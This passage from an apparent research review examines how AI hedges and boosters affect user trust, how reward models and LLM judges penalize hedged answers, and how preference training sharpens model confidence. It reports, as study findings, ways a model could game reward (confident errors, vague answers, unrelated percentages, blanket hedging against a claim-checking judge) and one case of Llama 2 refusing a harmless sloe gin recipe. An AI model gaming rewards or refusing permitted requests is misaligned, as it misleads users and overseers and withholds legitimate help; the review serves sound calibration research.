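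In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each response began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of the answer. Some responses then gave a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others gave a short one, and the briefest, typically nine words, contained only the answer and the statement of confidence.

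People's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with longer explanations, but these didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses, and there was moderate evidence that the true values were equal. Since raters tend to prefer longer answers, preference training could make a model more convincing without making its errors easier to spot.

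The hedged explanations sometimes differed in content as well as tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Telling a model to express doubt can evidently lead it to invent reasons for doubt, so some of the readers' lower confidence may have been a reaction to errors like this one.

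To estimate the effect of matching wording to confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reused the ratings from this second experiment. They set two cut-offs for the model's internal confidence and kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match it. With cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, they would keep a rating of a "not sure" explanation only if the model's confidence was 0.4 or lower. In the remaining ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with normal explanations.

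This was a simulation, so nobody used a model with matched wording. Participants saw many hedges that didn't fit the model's confidence, and the researchers discarded the ratings for those afterwards. They also chose the cut-offs with an optimization procedure, though they report that the results weren't particularly sensitive to the choice. A real system might do better than the simulation if people learned to trust its hedges, as Zhou and colleagues' players did.

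The better judgments didn't lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and matched wording didn't make those choices more accurate. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help much because people usually had no better one. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

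An earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley cite in a 2026 paper, had a similar result. People accepted an AI's confident recommendations more readily than its unconfident ones, but their decisions didn't improve because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may be why hedges helped them.

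A chatbot user can often also check another source. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that an indicator of confidence could show "how much research I should put in myself". Hedges used this way could help people spend less effort checking reliable answers, as well as avoid errors on doubtful ones. Experiments that measure only the accuracy of the final answer would not measure the reduced effort.

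### Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty

A deployed model has to decide when to hedge without knowing which of its answers are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how people respond to seeing a model's own estimates of its uncertainty. The study followed Kim and colleagues' design, with 192 participants and eight medical questions, but displayed the estimates next to the answers and did not change the answers' tone. One group saw a percentage for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with percentages for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red.

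None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. People without any display got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67%. The diagram made people click on the AI's sources less often, for 32% of the questions compared with 56% in the group with no display.

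One likely reason is that the estimates were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used whatever estimates the model produced, and they note that current methods often assign high confidence to wrong answers. A low uncertainty score on such an answer may reassure people who would otherwise have checked it. A wordless display may also be easier to ignore than a sentence that starts with "I'm not sure."

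Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared hedges based on a model's uncertainty with hedges based on the truth. Their 210 participants read recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told an AI, GPT-4.1, which piece to place and where. The AI chose from 24 similar-looking pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink piece" might fit several, and the person couldn't see which one it picked. Participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each placement or step in, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to explain.

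The AI picked the right piece only 36% of the time in these recordings. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first kept the AI's original messages. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, and two more added hedges to those descriptions. In one of these, the researchers hedged roughly half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged whenever the AI's own uncertainty was above a set level. They measured this uncertainty by asking the AI how likely each available piece was to be the intended one. The fifth version kept the original messages but let participants see the board.

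| Version | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| Descriptions | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| Descriptions, hedges on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
| Descriptions, hedges from the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |
| Original messages, visible board | 65% | 30% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. The descriptions helped them catch some of the errors without accepting fewer right placements, even though the AI sounded as confident as before. Specific details that a user can check might help chatbot users in a similar way, at least when they know enough to notice a mismatch.

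Well-placed hedges helped further. When the researchers hedged a wrong placement, people accepted it 34% of the time, compared with 59% with descriptions alone. Acceptance of right placements fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. People who read these hedges made decisions about as well as people who could see the board.

Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty had no clear benefit. On the wrong placements they flagged, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. They also flagged some right placements, where acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges of this kind can do more harm than good. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements was 10 points with these hedges and 21.5 points with descriptions alone, which is consistent with that conclusion, but the difference wasn't statistically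 significant. These hedges were clearly worse than the well-placed ones.

The AI's uncertainty was a particularly weak guide in this experiment. Of the placements it flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements in the recordings, so flagging placements at random would have worked almost as well. On these turns, the AI's belief in the piece it chose had an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. When the game offered several similar pieces, the AI often chose the wrong one with almost as much confidence as it would have had in the right one. Steyvers and colleagues' models had AUCs of at least 0.75, so the puzzle result doesn't rule out a benefit from hedging on factual questions, where internal confidence can be a much better guide.

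Both sets of hedges made the AI sound about equally unsure. Its apparent confidence fell from about 86 out of 100 to 58.5 when the hedges were well placed and to 56.6 when they were not. The benefit of hedging therefore depends on where the hedges fall, but hedging might lower the AI's ratings by about the same amount either way. The experiment doesn't show how large that drop would be, because participants didn't rate their satisfaction.

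## Tests of reward models and automated judges

During preference training, a reward model scores the language model's answers, so any penalty it gives hedges affects training directly. Researchers can measure that penalty by changing only the words that express confidence in an answer and comparing the scores of the two versions. Unlike most pairs in preference datasets, the two versions make the same claim. The method also works for LLM judges, which developers use to grade answers and sometimes to supply training rewards.

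A reward model scores each answer separately, so the scores can't reflect that "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" name the same city. If the model can't determine whether Nouakchott is correct, it may score the hedged answer lower just because hedged answers in its training data were more often bad.

### An early open reward model

Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on the four preference datasets in which Zhou's team counted hedges. The model is built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model than those behind recent reward models. The researchers gave it 183 question–answer pairs about capital cities, with answers that drew on 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86.

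The gap between plain and hedged responses is 4.03 − (−1.86) = 5.89 points. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a predicted chance of winning:

σ(5.89) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5.89)) ≈ 0.997.

The reward model therefore predicts that raters would pick the plain answer over the hedged one about 99.7% of the time, and over the boosted one 96% of the time. The human choices it was trained on were far less one-sided, since texts with a hedge won about 47% of the time.

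The 99.7% figure probably overstates the penalty for hedging in a complete answer. According to the paper's description, the responses were only opening phrases, so the reward model had little to score except tone. Fein and colleagues later tested the same reward model on full answers. It scored right answers higher without hedging than with it 49% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset and on whether it could identify the right answer.

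### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence as a number. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. They also added an instruction to the prompt to give a confidence score after the answer.

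Researchers gave the reward model ArmoRM two copies of each better answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low confidence score. ArmoRM rated the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. That preference is reasonable for good answers, but ArmoRM also favoured high confidence on the worse answers, by 2,598 to 374. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, ArmoRM's accuracy at picking the better answer fell from 92% to 41%.

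The bias was often much weaker without the added instruction. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the high-confidence copy won for six of the models. The last two are chat models whose own word probabilities serve as the reward.

| Model | Better answers, with instruction | Worse answers, with instruction | Better answers, no instruction | Worse answers, no instruction |
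|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 87% | 80% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-700k | 96% | 94% | 71% | 72% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 82% | 65% | 59% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 74% | 67% | 41% | 39% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 60% | 59% | 62% | 62% |

Ordinary prompts rarely ask for a confidence score, so the last two columns are probably closer to everyday training. Most of the models still favoured high confidence there, but ArmoRM scored high and low confidence almost equally on the worse answers, and StableLM favoured low confidence. Most of the models also favoured high confidence a little less on the worse answers, so answer quality had some influence.

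A score at the end of an answer is also an unusual way to express doubt. The instruction described the score as confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", so a reward model might treat a 2 as a rating of the whole answer, whereas a hedge like "I think it's Nouakchott" is much milder.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues tested ordinary hedges on a much larger scale, using about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from GSM8K-MC (school maths), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). The plain version of each answer was "The answer is…" and the hedged version was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

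Four of the five reward models were recent. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B), ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test that Leng and colleagues used. The fifth was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model.

The researchers compared the results with their ideal ranking, in which even a hedged right answer scores higher than any wrong one, and a wrong answer scores higher with a hedge than without.

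All five models broke the rule for wrong answers, generally scoring them higher without the hedge. The table shows how often the hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher than the unhedged version in each dataset. The second column shows how much less often a model ranked the right answer above a wrong one when only the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Hedged wrong answer won: maths | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
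|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a wrong answer without hedging scored higher than a hedged right one more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the wrong answer higher on about 74% of the maths problems and 54% of the MMLU questions. A language model trained with it could therefore receive a higher reward for a confident error than for a correct answer that sounded unsure.

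The newer models penalized hedging more than DeBERTa did, even though they were much better at recognizing right answers. Judging from the figures, DeBERTa picked the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, which is no better than guessing.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the penalty for hedging depended on a reward model's ability to identify the right answer. They split the questions by whether the model ranked the right answer first when neither answer was hedged. On maths, the four newer models scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time in both groups. This suggests that the models didn't rely on tone only when they couldn't judge the answer.

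AllenAI-Llama-8B came much closer to the ideal on PlausibleQA. It scored the plain version above the hedged one 85% of the time when it could identify the right answer, but only 24% of the time when it couldn't. It was the only model that usually scored wrong answers higher with a hedge, and it did so only on this dataset. PlausibleQA is the dataset most like the question about Mauritania, so the penalty on factual questions may depend heavily on the reward model. All five models favoured hedged wrong answers least in maths, where doubt may seem least appropriate because the answer can be worked out.

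A confidence-matched style can earn more reward in training only if hedging raises the scores of wrong answers. On maths, the newer models scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain one less than 6% of the time, so hedging would nearly always lose reward, however unsure the language model was. With AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, hedging only doubtful answers could gain reward. The confidence level below which hedging would raise reward can't be calculated from the published rates, because they don't show how many points each hedge gained or lost.

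The test may overstate the penalty for hedging in a typical chat. Its answers were one sentence long, so the hedge often made up more than half of the text. The wording was also close to "I am not sure but", which people rated poorly in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments on sports advice. A "probably" in the middle of a long answer might be penalized much less. Even so, the researchers removed most of the penalty with a simple correction to the models' internal representations, which suggests that the test measured a real and fairly simple bias.

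In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and checked which label got the highest score. A good reward model should favor higher labels more often on questions it gets right. The correlation between the chosen label and the reward model's accuracy was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa. The two Llama models' preferences among labels therefore partly tracked their accuracy, even though the same models heavily penalized hedges.

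### LLM judges and hedged answers

An LLM judge can read both answers in a pair and can also receive a reference answer, so it has less need to rely on tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to test whether hedges and boosters still affect judges. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common examples of each to existing answers, and people checked and corrected the results.

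In one part of EMBER, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and one response, and marks the response right or wrong. In the other, it receives a right and a wrong response to the same instruction and picks the right one. The table shows results for correct GPT-4 responses in the first part, and for pairs in which the wrong response stayed plain in the second.

| Judge | Right answer accepted: plain | Right answer accepted: hedged | Right answer picked: both plain | Right answer picked: only the right one hedged |
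|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |

GPT-4o rejected many more correct answers when they were hedged, even though it had the reference answer. Some of the hedges may have been unclear. For example, a judge could have mistaken an answer that began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" for an abstention. GPT-4-turbo was the exception in the marking task and accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged.

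The judges also penalized boosters, though less than hedges. When the right response in a pair had a booster and the wrong one was plain, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.6 points. Most judges therefore favoured plain answers over boosted ones and boosted ones over hedged ones, the order Zhou and colleagues found in the OpenAssistant reward model.

Tone had almost no effect on people doing the marking task. Nine annotators, in three groups of three, marked the same 100 answers in plain, boosted or hedged form. Their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and boosted versions and 87.0% for the hedged one. They had reference answers and were judging correctness, so the result doesn't show how much they would like the hedged answers. It does suggest that human raters with an answer key can be less influenced by tone than some LLM judges with one.

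The researchers also compared whole models, using Llama 3 70B as the judge. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% when they added hedges to GPT-4o's answers and left GPT-3.5-turbo's unchanged. Adding hedges to all of a stronger model's answers could therefore make it look much worse on a leaderboard that used this judge. If a model hedged only when unsure, its win rate would presumably fall less.

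### More recent judges

EMBER's judges are now old, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, along with several reward models, on a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had an LLM make the better answer sound less assertive and the worse one more assertive, while changing as little else as possible. They then counted how often a judge that had picked the better answer in the original pair switched to the worse one.

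| Judge or reward model | Correct choices that switched |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4% |

General-purpose models did better than most models trained specifically as judges, such as Prometheus. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that such training may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. They attribute better results to reasoning before the verdict and, for reward models, to larger and cleaner preference datasets. The newest judges in the study date from 2025, so current ones may resist the effect even better.

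Skywork-Llama-8B did very well on this JudgeBiasBench test, although hedges lowered its accuracy by 27 points in Fein and colleagues' test. One reason could be that JudgeBiasBench uses full-length answers, so a judge can base its decision on much more than tone. The benchmark's example also pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one that begins with "Undoubtedly", and neither answer hedges. If other pairs work the same way, the test partly measures whether boosters help wrong answers, and a judge that penalizes boosters would do well even if it also penalized hedges.

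The researchers' filtering may also have lowered the rates. After the rewriting, they kept only the pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human ranking, which left 351 of 500. This removed pairs where the rewriting had accidentally changed the content, but it may also have removed those where tone was most persuasive. Some of the remaining switches, however, were probably noise. Across all the biases in the benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B switched from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times.

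These results make a large penalty less likely when a strong judge compares detailed answers, but they don't rule out a large penalty for hedges on short factual answers. A closer retest of EMBER would use current judges and add the same hedge to both right and wrong answers.

### Length and padding

Developers have spent years trying to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that some of these efforts overcorrected. They used right solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and wrong ones, averaging 184. They then had an LLM pad the right solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the final answer. A reward model with no length bias would pick the right solution equally often with and without the padding.

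| Reward model | Right solution picked: concise | Right solution picked: padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones unless the right ones were longer. The newer models, by contrast, chose a concise wrong solution more often when the right one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

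Despite this reversal, the newer reward models still tended to score longer answers higher on the more varied answers in RewardBench 2. The correlation between length and reward was 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of this correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better. But in JudgeBiasBench's length test, AllenAI-Llama-8B switched from the better answer to the worse one in 38% of cases, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so in about 16%. A short answer from an uncertain model could therefore still score lower than a longer, worse one.

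Length doesn't explain the hedge penalty, at least for DeBERTa, because hedges add words and DeBERTa rewarded longer answers. But the length and hedging biases can interact during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* used Skywork-Llama-8B to train a small Llama model. The small model's stated confidence stayed at its original level without a length penalty, but adding one made the model overconfident. Tests on fixed pairs of answers would miss this effect, because it appears only in the new answers a model learns to write.

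### Vague answers and other forms of doubt

A model that loses points for hedging could avoid the penalty by being vague. "Mauritania's capital is a large city near the Atlantic" is true and sounds confident, but it doesn't name the city. It gives the reader less to check than a hedged answer, which would name a city and warn that the name may be wrong.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models and LLM judges favour vague answers more than people do. They define vagueness as making many non-specific claims in place of a few specific ones. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

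In one study, researchers used a language model to produce vague and specific versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, and had three people judge each pair. They compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reward models' scores conflicted with the human majority's choice on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness was also among the features on which the LLM judges' choices differed most from people's.

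Reward models may have learned to favour vague claims because these are hard to prove wrong, so raters penalize them less. But the vague answers also covered more aspects of the subject, so the models may have been rewarding breadth. Either way, a model trained on these scores could learn to replace "I think it's Nouakchott" with a safer, less useful answer. Counting hedges wouldn't reveal the change, because a vague answer may not contain any.

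Some ways of expressing doubt may raise a score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) analysed 50 pairs of answers to find out what the reward model RM-Mistral-7B rewards, and lists "quantified uncertainty" among six mechanisms that a language model might exploit for undeserved reward. The sample is small, but the finding fits Gaertig and Simmons's result that people like advice such as "There is a 57% chance". If other reward models behave the same way, "I'm about 70% sure it's Nouakchott" might lose fewer points than "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", or even gain some. A language model could exploit this by adding percentages unrelated to its internal confidence.

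Hedging can also pay off when a judge looks for false claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to caption images, using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. The researchers worried that the model might game the judge by hedging everything, presumably because a judge is less likely to count a hedged claim as an error. They therefore multiplied the reward by

e^(−0.1 × number of excess hedges),

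so that one excess hedge cuts it by about 10% and five cut it by about 39%. Longer captions can include more hedges before the penalty applies, which leaves room for occasional doubt. The rule only counts hedges, however, and doesn't check whether they appear on the claims the model is least sure of.

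## How preference training changes a model's tone

Raters and reward models that penalize hedging affect users only if their scores change the finished model. To look for such a change, researchers have compared models before and after preference training, some by the wording of answers and others by the probabilities the models assigned to them. Papers often use "overconfidence" for both, but wording and probabilities can change independently.

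### Assertive wording and sharper probabilities

Suppose that, before preference training, a model names Nouakchott 60% of the time and Nouadhibou 40% of the time, and always starts with "I think". Training could make the model sound more assertive by removing "I think", without changing the 60–40 split. Or it could raise Nouakchott to 95% and keep "I think". The probabilities would then be sharper, meaning more concentrated on one option, but the tone would still be tentative.

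To measure tone, researchers count hedges and boosters or ask people how assertive an answer sounds. To measure sharpness, they read the model's probabilities or check how often repeated samples agree. They also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which can differ from the confidence its wording conveys. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a number. In the same paper, strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty turned 32 of 34 wrongly certain statements into uncertain ones but did not change the numerical confidence ratings.

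Even a model without preference training can use wording that doesn't match its probabilities. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese language model whose internal signals of uncertainty never affected its wording, even though its training texts contained expressions of doubt.

The two effects can still interact, because a model assigns a probability to hedged wording just as it does to any other wording. Suppose a model answers plainly 60% of the time and hedges 40% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If training sharpens all the model's choices by raising the odds to the fifth power, they become 7.6 to 1, and the model answers plainly 88% of the time. This can happen even if no rater dislikes hedges. The same sharpening would make a model that initially hedged 60% of the time hedge 88% of the time.

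### Hedges and boosters before and after training

In the best-known study of tone, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3 at three stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), and after preference training. They also compared Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. The base and supervised models used more hedges than boosters (words that express certainty), while the preference-trained models generally did the reverse.

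A penalty for hedging would produce this result, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers used prompts that asked for expressions of certainty or doubt, such as "Please answer the question and provide your certainty level." Without such a request, only 5% of answers from the chat models they tested contained any. The results therefore show which expressions a model uses when asked for one, and are weaker evidence of its usual tone. Base models are also worse at following instructions, so some of their hedges may have had little to do with the request.

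The Llama 2 chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so only the GPT-3 comparison can separate their effects. The smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant were exceptions, as they hedged more than they boosted.

Accuracy may also explain part of the reversal. Across the nine chat models in the study, answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, so the markers gave some indication of accuracy. A version that gets more answers right should use more boosters, and the count of markers doesn't adjust for this.

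Hosking and colleagues plotted people's ratings of different models' assertiveness against ratings of quality. At any given quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive. The researchers suggest that preference training may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness by more than its quality.

The paper calls this evidence preliminary, since the two models had different base models and training data. Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores, so the main difference in method was that Llama 2 learned from ratings of answers it produced during training, while Command learned from ratings of existing answers. The comparison therefore can't show how preference training affects tone in general, but it does show that a developer can use human ratings and still get a well-rated model with a fairly modest tone.

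Llama 2 was assertive on some topics but cautious on others. When asked how to make sloe gin, it produced a warning that the recipe could be tricky, illegal or harmful, and gave no instructions. Preference training can evidently make a model cautious about safety even if it makes the model sound more certain about facts.

### Stated confidence after reinforcement learning

Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering questions that test common sense. They compared two supervised models with their preference-trained versions, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by DPO. The supervised models gave a range of scores, while the preference-trained ones gave mostly high scores.

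The effect on calibration is less clear. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning and tested them on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew in only about half of the 24 comparisons, although the researchers conclude that ordinary training worsened calibration. Accuracy often rose, which narrows the gap for a model that always claims to be sure. On maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and calibration error add up to nearly 1 both before and after training, which suggests that the model claimed almost complete certainty throughout.

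Another experiment by Leng and colleagues is the closest to a test of cause and effect. They added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, then trained one copy of each model with the original reward model and another with a corrected one. The corrected reward model had been trained to reward high confidence scores on good answers and low confidence scores on bad ones. The table shows Llama 3's results on the common-sense questions, without step-by-step reasoning. The last column is accuracy plus calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

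| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| With confidence requests, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | Nearly 100% |
| With confidence requests, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model. Accuracy is almost the same, but stated confidence is about 11 points lower with the corrected reward model. On Llama 3, the correction reduced calibration error on all six datasets, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A reward model's bias can therefore affect the model it trains, at least for confidence scores.

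Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, raised the implied average by only about a point. Its training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the bias towards high scores had little chance to affect training. But a model can hedge in almost any answer, so a penalty on hedging could affect training much more often. Leng and colleagues didn't count hedges, so their results don't show whether this happens.

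### Confident errors at each stage

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness in the base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked 22,267 factual questions and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this mean was at least 0.95. Tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models.

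The study concerns the internal confidence a model would need to hedge well. It doesn't test hedging itself, because the prompts told the models to answer "with only the entity name", and a model that obeyed would write "Nouakchott" whether it gave that answer a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers published a copy from each stage. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which a program rewards the model for getting a task right. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first pieces of the answer.

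| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.1% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| Checkable answers | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Confident errors grew 13.7-fold from the first stage to the last, because the models gave 4.2 times as many confident answers and the share of those answers that were wrong grew 3.3-fold. Most of the new confident answers were still right. The fall in entropy is equivalent to a drop from about 38 equally likely first pieces to about 7.

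Supervised fine-tuning roughly quadrupled confident errors before the model saw any preference pairs. DPO then caused the largest absolute increase, 1.63 percentage points. The last stage raised the total by another 37%, even though it uses a program that checks answers and doesn't reward a confident tone. Human preferences therefore can't be the only reason that models state wrong answers more confidently.

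The exact multiples may not be reliable. An average of 0.95 over three pieces means a probability of only about 0.86 for the whole answer, so the threshold is less strict than it sounds. The paper's tables are also inconsistent, listing 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama 3.1 base model on the same number of questions. In one table, the tuned version answers fewer questions correctly than the base model, and in another it answers more.

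A second series of models, based on Mistral 7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the supervised model answered in sentences, and the choice of ordinary words such as "the" lowered its average probability. With the threshold at 0.80, the number of confident errors was slightly higher for the supervised model than for the base model. Entropy at the first piece, which doesn't depend on an answer's length, fell at every stage.

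Chat formatting also accounts for much of the difference in confident errors between base and tuned models. Huang and colleagues removed the special markers that set off the user's message in a chat and gave three tuned models a bare question. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The base models made between 18 and 92. The researchers attribute most of the increase over the base models to changes in the models' weights, but removing the chat format eliminated 49% to 85% of it. The comparison isn't exact because the bare prompts also lacked the worked examples that the base models received.

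Sharpening makes it harder to match tone to confidence. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers to questions that had produced confident errors, 68% of the errors kept recurring. They report that agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones, barely better than guessing. Matching a tuned model's tone to this agreement would therefore leave many false answers sounding confident.

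### Why rewards for right answers sharpen probabilities

Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to commit to its best guess. Suppose a model's evidence gives a 60% probability that the answer to a question is Nouakchott and a 40% probability that it is Nouadhibou. If the model names each city in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always says Nouakchott, it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability of saying Nouakchott towards 1, even though the evidence has not become stronger. This resembles the incentive to guess on a benchmark, except that the training changes the model's probabilities as well as its decision to answer.

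Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives another reason. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model has sampled itself, and the model mostly samples words it already favours, so training tends to strengthen its existing preferences. Rewarding a word in one context can also raise its probability in others, because the model represents different texts in similar ways. In two small models, the average similarity between those representations was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

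*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, a 2025 paper on how training stages reshape a model's internal representations, reports that the outputs of a later Tülu model also became narrower after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved more competition maths problems than the version before this training. With 256 attempts, the earlier version solved more, presumably because its attempts were more varied.

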